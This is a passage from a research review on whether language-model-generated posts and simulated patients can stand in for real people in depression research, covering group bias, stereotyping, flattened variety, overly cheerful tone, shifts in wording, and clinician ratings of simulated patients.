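Dividing this by the same quantity for group B and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds ratio, which is positive when group A uses the category more and negative when group B does. The background counts serve as the prior and keep rare words from producing extreme ratios. If group A uses a word three times and group B uses it once, the raw ratio is about 3. Adding 50 background uses to each group's count lowers the ratio to about 53/51, or 1.04. The background corpus came from research on depression and post-traumatic stress on Twitter.

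The largest score in the paper is 8.49. If this were a raw log-odds ratio, one group's odds would be almost 5,000 times the other's, so the scores are almost certainly standardised, with each ratio divided by its standard error. If so, a score beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual if two groups didn't differ. But Mori and colleagues tested dozens of categories on seven pairs of groups, so a few such scores would occur by chance. Standardised scores also grow with the amount of text, so a researcher can increase them by generating more.

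Some contrasts are far too strong to be due to chance. Compared with white narrators, Hispanic narrators scored 7.48 for words about home and 7.18 for family, and African American narrators scored 3.40 for health. Asian narrators scored 4.06 for work compared with African American narrators. Their scores for achievement words were only 1.5 to 1.6. The gender contrasts are weaker still. Words about money leaned towards men by 1.02 and words about health by 0.95, although topic modelling showed more about health in the women's texts.

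Mori and colleagues checked these contrasts against the UMD-ODH survey answers and other studies of people, including one of an online support community and one of American adults early in the pandemic.

| Contrast in HeadRoom | Human evidence | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Women mention health and relationships more than men | Same in the survey answers | Yes |
| Men mention finances more than women | Women mention them more in the survey answers | No |
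| African American narrators mention health more | Same in the support community | Yes |
| African American narrators mention family more than white ones | Pandemic study differs | No |
| Asian narrators mention school more | Same in earlier studies | Yes |
| Asian narrators mention COVID-19 more | Pandemic study found Hispanic people severely affected | No |
| Hispanic narrators mention finances, school, family and politics more | Similar in the survey answers and pandemic study | Yes |
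| Hispanic narrators use more social words than African American ones | They use fewer in the support community | No |
| White narrators mention finances less | Same in the survey answers and pandemic study | Yes |
| African American narrators mention racism and police violence more | No such topic in the survey answers | Unknown |
| Hispanic narrators mention immigration more | No such topic in the survey answers | Unknown |

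GPT-3's text and the human evidence agree on the direction of five of the nine group differences that can be compared, and guessing would get four or five right. This count is rough, since splitting the Hispanic row into its four stressors would raise it. The COVID-19 contradiction is weaker than the others, because a group hurt more by the pandemic does not necessarily write about it more often. Still, the table gives little support for using GPT-3 to find out how groups differ.

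### When the prompt leaks into the results

Some contrasts may exist because GPT-3 repeated words from its instructions. The clearest sign is that the first keyword of the generated school topic is "asian", and none of its top five keywords are about school.

If GPT-3 often wrote sentences like "As an Asian woman, I am expected to succeed", the topic model would group "asian" with "expect" and "succeed", as it did here. Finding more of that topic in texts with an Asian narrator would then be close to circular, because the topic includes the word "asian". The gender results have the same problem, since the two largest scores were for the categories "female" (3.95) and "male" (4.06 in the men's direction), which phrases such as "as a man" would produce. The highest score for African American narrators against white ones was 5.88, for words about seeing. Mori and colleagues don't explain it,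 but if LIWC counts colours as visual words, narrators who call themselves Black would raise that score too.

Even if a researcher deletes identity words before the analysis, those words have already influenced the rest of the text. A language model picks each word based on what usually follows the words before it. After "As an Asian woman", the most likely continuations come from texts in which someone chose to mention that a woman was Asian, and many of those texts are about being Asian.

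### A stereotype compared with a real difference

Suppose researchers ask 100 Black and 100 white people with depression about their main stressor, and 24 of the Black respondents and 18 of the white ones name health. The real gap is 6 percentage points. Three models then answer the same question:

| Source | Black, naming health | White, naming health | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | 18% | 6 points |
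| Model A | 26% | 20% | 6 points |
| Model B | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Model C | 21% | 21% | 0 points |

Model A reproduces the real difference. Model B gets the direction right but makes the gap more than seven times too large, which turns a real difference into a stereotype by treating worry about health as a defining feature of being Black and depressed. Model C erases the difference. A comparison that checks only the direction of the difference, such as the one for HeadRoom, would count both A and B as successes.

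*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) measured such gaps in eight models' answers to an American opinion survey from 2017 to 2021. It defined a gap as the share of people in a group who would have to change their answers for the group's distribution to match the whole population's. On a question about worry over paying bills, the real gap for people earning $100,000 or more was 22%, while GPT-4o-mini's was in the right direction but 2.5 times as large, at 55%. On worry about jobs, the real gap for Hispanic respondents was 23%, but GPT-4o-mini gave them the same answers as everyone else. Its average gap for race was still correct, at 8%, which shows how exaggerated and missing differences can cancel out in an average.

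HeadRoom's prompts name both a race and a gender, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos also tested whether models use two demographic characteristics at once. In real respondents, the effects of the two characteristics roughly add up. In the simulated answers, the error for a combined group, such as Black women, usually resembled the error for one of its parts (Black people or women) more than the sum of the two errors. This happened in 79% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers calibrated this measure on GPT-4o-mini and estimated that a model that combined both characteristics perfectly would score 40%, while one that always ignored one of them would score 84%. Models were especially likely to ignore race and religion, and GPT-4o-mini ignored minority identities while using "white" too often.

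*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) found that race had the smallest effect on how simulated questionnaire items related to each other, even though it strongly influenced what GPT-3 wrote in HeadRoom. The paper suggests that racial bias may lie in wording and storytelling instead. This remains an open question, but if the suggestion is right, correct survey answers would be poor evidence that a model can write fair posts.

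### Caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) measured exaggeration in open-ended text. They define a caricature as text that shows both individuation and exaggeration. Text shows individuation if a reader or program can tell it apart from text generated for an unspecified "person", and exaggeration if it plays up the persona's defining features at the expense of the topic. Individuation alone is harmless, since groups do differ on some subjects.

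The researchers asked GPT-4 to write forum comments as 15 personas on various topics, with 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic. A classifier tested for individuation, meaning whether a persona's comments could be distinguished from an ordinary person's. To measure exaggeration, the researchers found the words typical of each persona when the prompt gave no topic, and the words typical of each topic when the prompt gave no persona. They then scored each comment from 0, if it resembled an ordinary person's comment on the topic, to 1, if it resembled what the persona wrote when given no topic.

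Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. Broad topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones. "Health" produced the most, and "Relationships" and "Finance and Business" were also in the top five. HeadRoom's prompts are about stress in general and name the persona's race, and caricature was most common under those conditions. Narrower prompts, such as ones about sleep after a job loss, might reduce it.

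The method is easy to run because it uses no human text. It can show that GPT-4 writes a Black persona's comments as if race were the topic, but without human text it can't show how often Black forum users bring up race. It also misses stereotypes that are part of the topic. For example, the "woman" persona had a low caricature score despite comments such as one expressing delight with a new vacuum cleaner.

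### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, collected human text and offer two reasons why models might portray groups badly. The first is the source of the training text. Online text rarely states its author's race or disability, and when it does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. A model asked to speak as a member of a group may therefore imitate what outsiders write about that group, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal. For example, when GPT-4 was asked for the views of a person with impaired vision on immigration, it mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border.

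Their second reason concerns flattening, which means producing less variety within a group than its real members show. Models learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the word that came next. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards likely answers over unusual ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If 15% of people give unusual answers, an ideal model would do so 15% of the time. Flattening must therefore come from imperfect learning or from later stages of training, such as those that teach a model to give answers people prefer. Wang and colleagues suspect later training in the case of the GPT models. A fault there may be easier to fix than one built into the basic method.

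To test both ideas, they recruited 3,200 people on Prolific. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered questions as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The identities covered race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender. Four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna, all run in mid-2023) gave 100 answers to each question for each identity. The questions covered life in America, politics and the labelling of offensive messages, but not depression.

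The researchers removed identity words and used six measures to test whether answers from four models were closer to those of group members or of outsiders, which gives 24 comparisons per question. When the question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America, generated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions combined, this was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women. These counts don't show how large the differences were. The pattern was also not consistent for Black and Asian personas, so the study's evidence of misportrayal is weaker for most of HeadRoom's racial groups than its title suggests.

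A language model may have written some of the supposedly human answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged that a model had probably written eight of the outsiders' answers for women and none of the women's own. For non-binary people, the researcher flagged six of the outsiders' answers and two of non-binary people's own. Wang and colleagues left these answers in the data. Generated text would resemble them, which could make it look closer to outsiders' answers than it really was, especially on measures that use only the closest human answer.

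The evidence of flattening is stronger. For nearly every combination of model, identity and measure, the generated answers varied less than the human ones. When the researchers placed each answer on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. Many generated answers about being non-binary described the same difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one real participant wrote about using both "he" and "they".

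Rennard and Xypolopoulos found the opposite in their survey data, where the simulated answers within each group were more spread out than the real ones. But they used a different task, mostly asking a model to estimate how 1,000 people would divide between fixed options, and a model's uncertainty can make that estimate more spread out. Wang and colleagues asked for one person's answer, 100 times. HeadRoom's posts also came from prompts for one person's response, so flattening is the more likely problem there.

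### Attempts to fix the portrayals

Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names that Americans associate with the group, such as "Darnell Pierre". This often brought the answers of Black personas closer to those of Black participants, though not on every model, and it helped less with white personas. They also raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. At 1.4 the output became incoherent, and its variety reached the human level on only one measure, a simple count of unusual words and phrases.

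*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested more prompts on newer models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Five models wrote self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. Text for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas was the most stereotyped and least varied. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. Using names, or giving the identity through a short mock interview, reduced the stereotyping. OLMo 2 7B, one of the smallest models, had the best results. HeadRoom told its model to act like a person of a given race and gender, and direct labels of this kind did worse in these tests.

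Lutz and colleagues assume that race and gender alone should make little difference to how people describe themselves. This is a reasonable starting point for short biographies but riskier in research on stressors, because a prompt that removed every difference between groups would score well on their measures and still produce Model C's error.

Wang and colleagues also object to prompts that contain only a race and a gender, even when the resulting text is accurate. They argue that using such prompts essentialises identity, because it implies that race and gender are what make people different and may encourage readers to see group differences as fixed and natural. They show that prompts with political views, personality types or even star signs produce as much variety as those with race or gender, so researchers who only want varied answers can use these instead. Researchers studying how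 stressors differ by race still have to name the groups. Surveys name groups too, but their respondents decide for themselves whether race is relevant to their answers.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that flattening occurs because a persona has a fixed identity, whereas people behave differently from one situation to the next, and that adding detail to the persona doesn't change this. It also cites a review of 63 persona studies, only 35% of which reported anything about how representative their personas were.

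### Group bias in generated mental-health text

The clearest recent example is *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026), in which two small open models wrote records for 12,960 invented patients with depressive or bipolar disorders. The patients covered every possible combination of details, so each White British patient had two counterparts who differed only in being Afro-Caribbean or first-generation Afro-Caribbean. Llama 3.2 3B mentioned marijuana 25 times in the records of White British patients and 1,189 times in those of the two Afro-Caribbean groups, which is about 24 times as often per record. It mentioned cocaine about 3.6 times as often. Mistral 7B mentioned marijuana only 1.5 times as often, so the size of the bias depended heavily on the model.

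The prompts differed only in ethnicity, so the extra drug use must have come from the model's associations with ethnicity. Each ethnicity had 17,280 records, and even the Afro-Caribbean versions mentioned marijuana only about three or four times per hundred records. A clinician could therefore read and approve a sizeable sample without noticing anything wrong.

Models can also infer a person's identity from signs of distress. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each one. GPT-4o described 30% of these people as LGBTQ+. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, the figure rose to 40%. With the highest score for psychoticism (a trait of coldness and nonconformity, not psychosis), it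 reached 94%. The researchers worry that such text presents minority identities as pathological. GPT-3.5's figure stayed below 1% throughout, which is inaccurately low.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 patient descriptions covering 18 medical conditions. The racial mix differed significantly from American statistics for every condition, and both models typically produced too many Black patients. Such descriptions would mislead anyone who used them to learn who gets these conditions.

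Models can also miss differences that clinicians have documented for decades. Western patients with depression tend to emphasise sadness and other emotional symptoms, while many East Asian patients report more fatigue, pain and other bodily symptoms. One older comparison found that 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to choose symptoms for depressed people from six countries. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 settings showed the expected pattern. The models chose largely the same symptoms for every country, and when they chose three or five, the differences between East and West were typically only 3 to 5 percentage points. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi helped in half the settings, but the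 improvement was statistically significant for only one model.

### Possible harms

These studies observed biased output. The harms that might follow are mostly inferred.

One risk is that people with depression go unrecognised. If a classifier is trained on generated posts in which Black writers worry about the police and East Asian writers describe sadness, it may overlook a Black man who writes about rent or a Japanese woman who writes about exhaustion. Mori and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians already overlook depression in minority groups, so this could worsen an existing problem. None of the studies here tested whether using generated text leads to missed patients. The closest evidence comes from *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, in which models diagnosed ambiguous cases that were identical apart from details such as ethnicity. The models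 diagnosed depression in 71% of Latine patients and 25% of white patients, and anorexia in 7% of Latine patients and 25% of white patients. A model that associates a group with depression can therefore miss other conditions. But the patients were invented, and the study did not involve generated training data.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) gave models short descriptions of people with depression and other conditions, varying their race and gender, and asked questions designed to reveal prejudice. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) found substantially more stigma in models' written reasoning than in their multiple-choice answers. A model can choose the tolerant option but justify it with a prejudiced argument. Neither study examined generated posts, but these are also free text, so a model that passes a multiple-choice test could still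 write depressed narrators who confirm readers' prejudices.

Wang and colleagues describe how members of a group lose influence over decisions about them when outsiders speak for the group. This harm doesn't depend on any single error. They give the example of autism, where parents and carers have often asked for medical treatment while autistic people wanted acceptance and practical accommodations. The harm in that history is documented, but the claim that language models would repeat it is a prediction. It is most plausible where generated text replaces human participants altogether.

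Clinicians could also pick up false beliefs from generated text during their training. *PSI-Bench* (2026) warns that simulated patients who lack the variety of real ones may bias trainees, but this too is an inference. To test it, researchers could randomly assign trainees to read either real or generated accounts of depression, then ask them all to assess the same real patients from several groups. The experiment would show harm if the trainees who read generated accounts more often missed depression in particular groups or assumed drug use that wasn't there.

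## Tone and wording of generated posts

A generated post can name a believable stressor and still not sound like somebody with depression. Compared with real posts, generated ones are usually more cheerful and differ in their use of small words such as "I" and "because". The change in tone may not affect a study that counts stressors, but the differences in small words are a problem for some depression research because it counts those words.

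### Cheerful posts from depressed personas

The starkest contrast comes from *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, published in May 2026. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher told GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression and write a social media post. Each post had to introduce the person and do one of six things, such as share the day's emotions or ask the community a question. Each model ran all 36 prompts ten times, producing 360 posts, 60 of them as a person with depression.

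The human posts came from six Reddit forums on the same subjects, and 204 of the 1,250 were from r/depression. The researchers scored sentiment with VADER, a program that adds up positive and negative scores for individual words. They also ran an automatic depression tagger that won a 2022 competition.

| Source | Positive sentiment | Moderate depression | Severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 47% | 26% | 20% |
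| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.4% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Mixtral | between the other two | 0.3% (one post) | 0% |

About 53% of the Reddit posts were negative. The tagger detected no depression in any GPT-4o-mini post, including the 60 in which the model played a depressed person. It detected depression in 15 (4.2%) of Gemini's posts, so it detected none in at least 45 of the 60 that Gemini wrote as a depressed person.

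The vocabulary differed in the same direction. "Journey", "excited" and "joy" were typical of the generated posts, and "job", "pain", "hate" and "money" of the real ones. However, the models also named the condition more often, using "depression" and "sadness", while Reddit users more often described experiencing it, using "depressed", "crying" and "tired". Bombieri and colleagues also noticed that the generated posts had a standard plot, from a challenge through growth to acceptance. Many of the real posts described exhaustion with no resolution.

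The tagger may not recognise depression in polished prose, so its zero for GPT-4o-mini is uncertain. One Mixtral post printed in the paper describes trouble getting out of bed, activities that no longer bring joy, and "a wave of sadness or hopelessness without warning". A reader would see signs of depression there, yet the tagger flagged at most one Mixtral post in 360. It may also flag too many human posts. Even if it flagged everything from r/depression, it must have flagged at least 36% of the posts from the other five forums. Some of those writers were probably depressed, but others may only have been complaining about pain or work. No human readers rated the posts for depression.

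The prompt also explains some of the gap. People seldom go to r/depression to introduce themselves, and many go there for advice or to be heard. The words most typical of the generated posts included "everyone", "introduce" and "Alex", which was apparently a common name for the narrators. A fairer comparison would prompt the models to write a post for r/depression and compare the results with only the 204 posts from that forum. All three models were small or old by 2026, and none of the studies discussed here repeats the test on current ones.

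It is also unclear how much distress the models removed and how much consolation they added. VADER gives one score to a whole post, so three sad sentences followed by four about resilience can come out positive. The paper's emotion figures are shares of all emotional words in a post, so adding joy lowers the share of sadness. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* found that factual news stories by three models had more than twice as many positive-emotion words as human ones, but not significantly fewer negative-emotion words. The Reddit words "crying" and "suicidal" suggest that the models did remove some distress from the disability posts, but added consolation probably accounts for part of the difference.

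### Why the posts are so positive

Bombieri and colleagues suspect that models learn to soften distress in the later stages of training, when companies teach them to avoid harmful output and to give answers people prefer. Either kind of training could have this effect, and so could the prompt.

Safety training should matter most on dangerous subjects. It would explain why HeadRoom never mentions suicide, and perhaps why the Mixtral post ends by telling readers with depression that they are not alone, but not why generated posts are cheerful about everyday life. When Bombieri and colleagues asked for posts by "a person", with no condition named, nearly all of them were positive too. In one, the narrator does yoga, eats homemade pasta and calls it a perfect day. Naming a disability lowered the mood a little, with all three models using relatively more words of sadness and fewer of joy.

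A general preference for agreeable text fits that pattern better. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) examined PRISM and UltraFeedback, two collections of model replies marked as preferred or rejected, and found that the preferred replies were significantly more positive in both. Training on such data could make a model sound upbeat. But those are replies to users, and a person who likes a friendly reply might still reject a cheerful imitation of a depressed person.

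Comparing a model before and after its later training gives more direct evidence. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) did this for three families of models, using conversations in which users repeatedly rejected the model's answers. The base models, which had learned only to continue text, produced negative emotion at similar rates. Later training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma, so the effect on emotional language depends on how the company trains the model. The distress in these conversations was about the model's own failures, so the result may not carry over to personas.

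*AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Base versions of Llama and Apertus, which had not been trained to follow instructions, were the hardest to tell from people. The models with that later training produced too little toxic language. This too points to the later training as a cause, although hostility is different from despair. Even without this training, base Llama differed significantly from Reddit users in all ten of the word categories where models most often went wrong, including several for emotion.

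*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that descriptions of imaginary people became more positive as the model invented more of the detail, which a bare persona prompt requires it to do. But asking a persona to introduce itself can't be the only cause of the positive tone, because the X replies that Münker and colleagues generated by prompting also contained significantly more positive emotion than the human replies.

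Prompts can also produce the opposite fault by making posts too clear. *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings*, which used only generated self-reports, warns that such texts are typically coherent and explicit about symptoms, whereas real patients may be indirect, ramble or deny having symptoms. SynSym's design encourages this fault because it has a model write expressions for each clinical symptom.

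An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would take the base and finished versions of one model and ask both for posts by the same depressed person, once as an introduction and once as a post to r/depression. If only the introductions were cheerful, the cause would be the prompt. If the finished model wrote more cheerfully than the base model with both prompts, the cause would be training. To distinguish safety training from a general tendency toward pleasant text, they could also ask for posts about a dull day at work, where there is nothing dangerous to avoid. None of these studies included that experiment with depressed personas.

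### LIWC scores for generated emotion

LIWC, the word-counting dictionary, also combines its categories into summary scores that run from 1 to 99. The Tone score is high when positive words outnumber negative ones. The Authentic score is high when the wording resembles personal, unguarded speech, but it is calculated from word counts and doesn't measure whether the writer is honest.

Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, used both scores to compare human texts with tweets from six models. Each model wrote 1,000 tweets for each of ten emotions between December 2024 and March 2025. The results for the three emotions closest to depression were mixed:

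| Emotion | Source | Tone | Authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | People | 1 | 99 |
| Sadness | DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 99 |
| Sadness | Jais 30B | 3 | 99 |
| Fear | People | 1 | 99 |
| Fear | GPT-4o | 31 | 99 |
| Fear | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 | 97 |
| Anger | People | 1 | 98 |
| Anger | GPT-4o | 93 | 92 |
| Anger | DeepSeek-V3 | 94 | 90 |

DeepSeek's sad tweets scored almost as positive as the scale allows, while those of Jais, a model built for Arabic, scored close to the human ones. Both models received the same prompt, so the difference must come from the models. Alsadhan reported scores for only two models per emotion, chosen because they were very far from the human score or very near it, so averaging them would be misleading. For disgust, the tweets from both reported models scored more negative than the human ones.

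The high Tone scores are hard to interpret because the prompt instructed the models to convey the emotion through style, without naming it or using a direct synonym. An angry tweet might read "Love waiting an hour for a bus", which a person would understand as anger but LIWC's dictionary would count as positive. The human writers were under no such restriction. Some of the apparent cheerfulness may therefore be sarcasm or understatement that LIWC can't detect.

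Alsadhan also reports that generated texts had inflated Authentic scores for nearly all emotions, though Tone is a bigger concern for depression research. The printed figures support the reported inflation for irony, sarcasm and anticipation, where people scored between 23 and 37 and most of the models shown scored around 90 or more, but not for sadness, fear or anger, where people already scored 98 or 99.

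Both measures are associated with depression in real speech. In recorded primary-care visits, *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) found that depressed patients had a less positive tone, a higher Authentic score and more first-person singular pronouns. DeepSeek's sad tweets match these patients on one of the two measures but show the opposite pattern on the other.

### Fine-tuning on real posts

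Training a model further on human text narrows the gap between generated and human writing. Münker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples per language, which took about 100 minutes on one graphics card. This brought the spread of meanings closer to that of human text and raised the similarity of grammatical patterns in English from 0.94 to 0.98. Similarity on a broader set of style measures rose from 0.84 to 0.90 in English but only from 0.79 to 0.80 in German. These similarity scores compare averages, so a model could score well even if its replies varied too little.

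Münker and colleagues trained a classifier to sort replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned, and it could still tell them apart, though not reliably. With the best combination of features, the English F1 scores were 0.80 for prompted replies, 0.64 for fine-tuned ones and 0.65 for human ones. With three equally common classes, guessing would score about 0.33. Fine-tuned replies were much easier to mistake for human ones than prompted replies were, but the classifier could often tell them apart. The political posts all dated from early 2023, and the study tested only one model.

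Pagan and colleagues report less encouraging results. Their classifier, which only had to tell human text from generated text, was right at least 87% of the time when the text was generated with ordinary persona prompts. Including examples of the user's style made the text somewhat harder to detect, but fine-tuning did not, and sometimes made it easier. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

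On Reddit, generated replies to the same post by different simulated users had a median similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.19 for replies by real users. Fine-tuning made the generated replies almost as varied as the real ones, but it did not bring them closer to what the real user being simulated had written.

How easily generated text can be detected is a poor guide to whether its emotions are realistic. Alsadhan's classifier recognised 95% of the generated tweets, but only 34% after the rewriting tool QuillBot had paraphrased them. The paraphrasing presumably didn't make the emotions in the tweets more human. Pagan and colleagues found that their models used far too many hashtags, which makes generated replies easy to spot but would hardly affect a study of stressors.

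How repetitive generated text is also depends on its length. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, measured repetitiveness by how far a file-compression program could shrink a text. Generated text shrank more than human writing, especially beyond about 20 sentences, but the difference faded in social media posts. A short generated post may therefore look normal even if the same model would become repetitive in a longer one.

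Neither reply study involved people known to have depression. Fine-tuning on posts from r/depression would probably make the output less cheerful, since cheerful posts would be rare in the training text. But fine-tuning requires thousands of real posts, and a researcher who already has them has less reason to replace them.

### Rewriting real posts

*LLM-Based Synthetic Dataset for Mental Health Text Analysis*, released in July 2026, pairs 5,184 forum posts with model rewrites. Its public description doesn't include the models' names or the prompt, and no paper analysing the data seems to have appeared.

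Pairing each human post with a model's rewrite avoids a problem in the disability study, where the human and generated posts differ in subject and purpose as well as author. If a woman writes that she can't sleep because her brother owes her money, the rewrite will also be about the brother, the money and the lost sleep, so any added hope must have come from the model. But the rewrite takes these details from her post, and a model given only a diagnosis might never have mentioned a brother. Nor is a bleak rewrite evidence that a persona prompt would produce equally bleak posts, because the original was already bleak.

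*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the closest published analysis and one of the few tests of wording on recent models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories, some of them from Reddit's r/OffMyChest. Each model rewrote every story three times, once to improve it, once with no goal beyond rewriting it, and once to improve it while keeping the author's voice and emotional tone, for a total of 2,700 rewrites.

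All three models changed 13 measures of style in the same direction. First-person pronouns, contractions and function words (such as "the" and "of") became rarer, while words became longer and vocabulary more varied. Asking a model to keep the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% but didn't reverse them. Words that give reasons also became rarer, and abstract wording became more common. The disability posts show a similar contrast, although those models wrote from scratch. "I" was the word most typical of the Reddit users, and "because" was among the top five.

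However, generation and rewriting don't always change text in the same way. Alsadhan's models generated tweets that were easier to read than the human ones, with shorter sentences and more common words, while van Nuenen's made the stories they rewrote more elaborate. Findings from the paired dataset would therefore apply to rewriting, and extending them to persona prompts would require further evidence.

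To check that the stories kept their meaning, Van Nuenen converted each text into a vector and compared the vectors. Originals and rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. These scores rule out wholesale changes of subject, but the method wouldn't reliably catch a small change that matters clinically, such as "I don't want to wake up" becoming "I struggle to face the day".

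The paired dataset would be more informative with a third version of each post, rewritten by a person, because rewriting by anyone changes a text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) included this human baseline for essays about self-driving cars. Human revisions typically changed the density of words for any emotion by less than 5%. Model revisions changed it much more, and increased both negative language and emotional language overall. Model rewrites aren't always milder than the originals, so researchers should measure how rewriting changes depression posts before assuming it softens them.

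### When the differences matter

Even slight changes in wording can seriously affect a study that counts words, because the differences linked to depression are also slight. In the primary-care recordings, negative-emotion words made up 0.75% of the conversation when the patient was depressed and 0.58% otherwise. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that users who scored 10 or more on a PHQ questionnaire, a common threshold for depression, used "I", negations and the past tense more in their messages than other users did, but each correlation was only about 0.12.

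A change in style doesn't distort a comparison between groups if it affects everyone equally. Suppose "I" makes up 10% of the words written by people with depression and 8% of the words written by others. If a model lowers both figures by two percentage points, the difference remains, but if it brings every text close to 6%, the difference nearly disappears. Van Nuenen found that rewritten stories became more alike in style, which suggests that rewriting would shrink such differences.

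*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) measured how rephrasing by language models affects the link between word choice and personal distress, the tendency to become upset when others suffer. Writers more prone to distress used more emotional words, with a correlation of 0.13 in the original texts. The correlation fell to between 0.06 and 0.09 after Gemini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 rephrased them. Chance could explain some of this small drop, and another word category became more strongly related to distress in one model's rewrites. Still, signs of depression may be weaker in rewritten posts than in the originals.

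Pronoun use hardly matters to a researcher who only wants to know which stressors people name. A cheerful tone might matter, if a paragraph about personal growth replaces one about rent. Tone matters more when estimating severity. A researcher who ran the depression tagger on GPT-4o-mini's posts would conclude that nobody in the sample was depressed.

Real posts vary in tone, so making every generated post sadder would not make them realistic. Bao and colleagues found that real posts about suicidal thoughts contained the most fear and sadness, while posts about sleep problems were much more muted. First-person singular pronouns predominated in both. A generated collection meant to show how people express depression would need muted posts about sleep as well as despairing ones, including some whose writers insist that they are fine.

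## Simulated patients in conversation

A simulated patient is a language model that plays a person with a mental disorder through a whole interview. Trainee counsellors practise on these models, and developers use them to test screening programs. Simulated patients matter for research with generated text because they produce self-disclosures on request and a clinician can question them, for instance by asking how long the low mood has lasted or returning to a vague answer. Clinicians have generally found individual simulated patients believable, but studies comparing many conversations have found the patients too similar to one another and too quick to recover.

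### How psychologists rated twelve personas

In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) built twelve simulated patients around the BDI-II, the second edition of the Beck Depression Inventory, which scores 21 symptoms from 0 to 3. They worked with three clinical psychologists to design a template that specifies each patient's name, age, gender, BDI-II score, up to four main symptoms, life history and way of speaking. The patients' scores range from 5 for Noah to 40 for Maria, out of a possible 63.

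A language model then wrote five sample dialogues between each persona and a therapist, one to convey overall severity and four to convey the main symptoms. A second model read them and estimated the persona's score. If the estimate was less than five points off, the final prompt included the dialogues along with the template. If not, the process started again with a refined prompt.

Two other psychologists interviewed every persona and rated it from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The overall mean was 3.92. The three qualities concerning conversation in general averaged 4.01 and the four concerning depression averaged 3.84, but individual qualities varied more. Fluency averaged 4.42, while "humanness" had the lowest average, at 3.58. Symptom realism averaged 4.08. The depression ratings were lower mainly because of engagement (3.67) and style of thinking (3.75).

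The engagement ratings are hard to interpret. Maria scored only 3.0, which Wang and colleagues consider fitting because severely depressed people often withdraw. On that reading, the psychologists were rating how engaged Maria was, and her low score is a sign of realism. Yet every low rating counts as a fault in the mean of 3.92. The psychologists also interviewed no real patients for comparison, so it is unclear whether a person with depression would have scored 3.9 or 5.

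Newer simulated patients get higher ratings. In *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT 5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro played patients with 23 psychiatric disorders. Three clinical psychologists rated 46 of the conversations, and the average scores were 4.65 out of 5 for the realism of the conversation and 4.85 for the realism of the patient's profile. These ratings may owe as much to the simulator's design as to the models. The simulator identifies which symptom a question is about and gives the model only a prepared description of that symptom, so the patient can't reveal everything at once. But the psychologists read just two conversations per disorder, too few to show whether simulated patients with the same disorder differ from each other.

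### Estimating a persona's depression score

eRisk, a yearly competition at the CLEF conference in detecting mental-health risks from online text, used the TalkDep personas as test material. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams interviewed the twelve personas through ChatGPT, mostly using another language model to write the questions. For each persona, the teams submitted an estimated BDI-II total, a severity band and up to four main symptoms.

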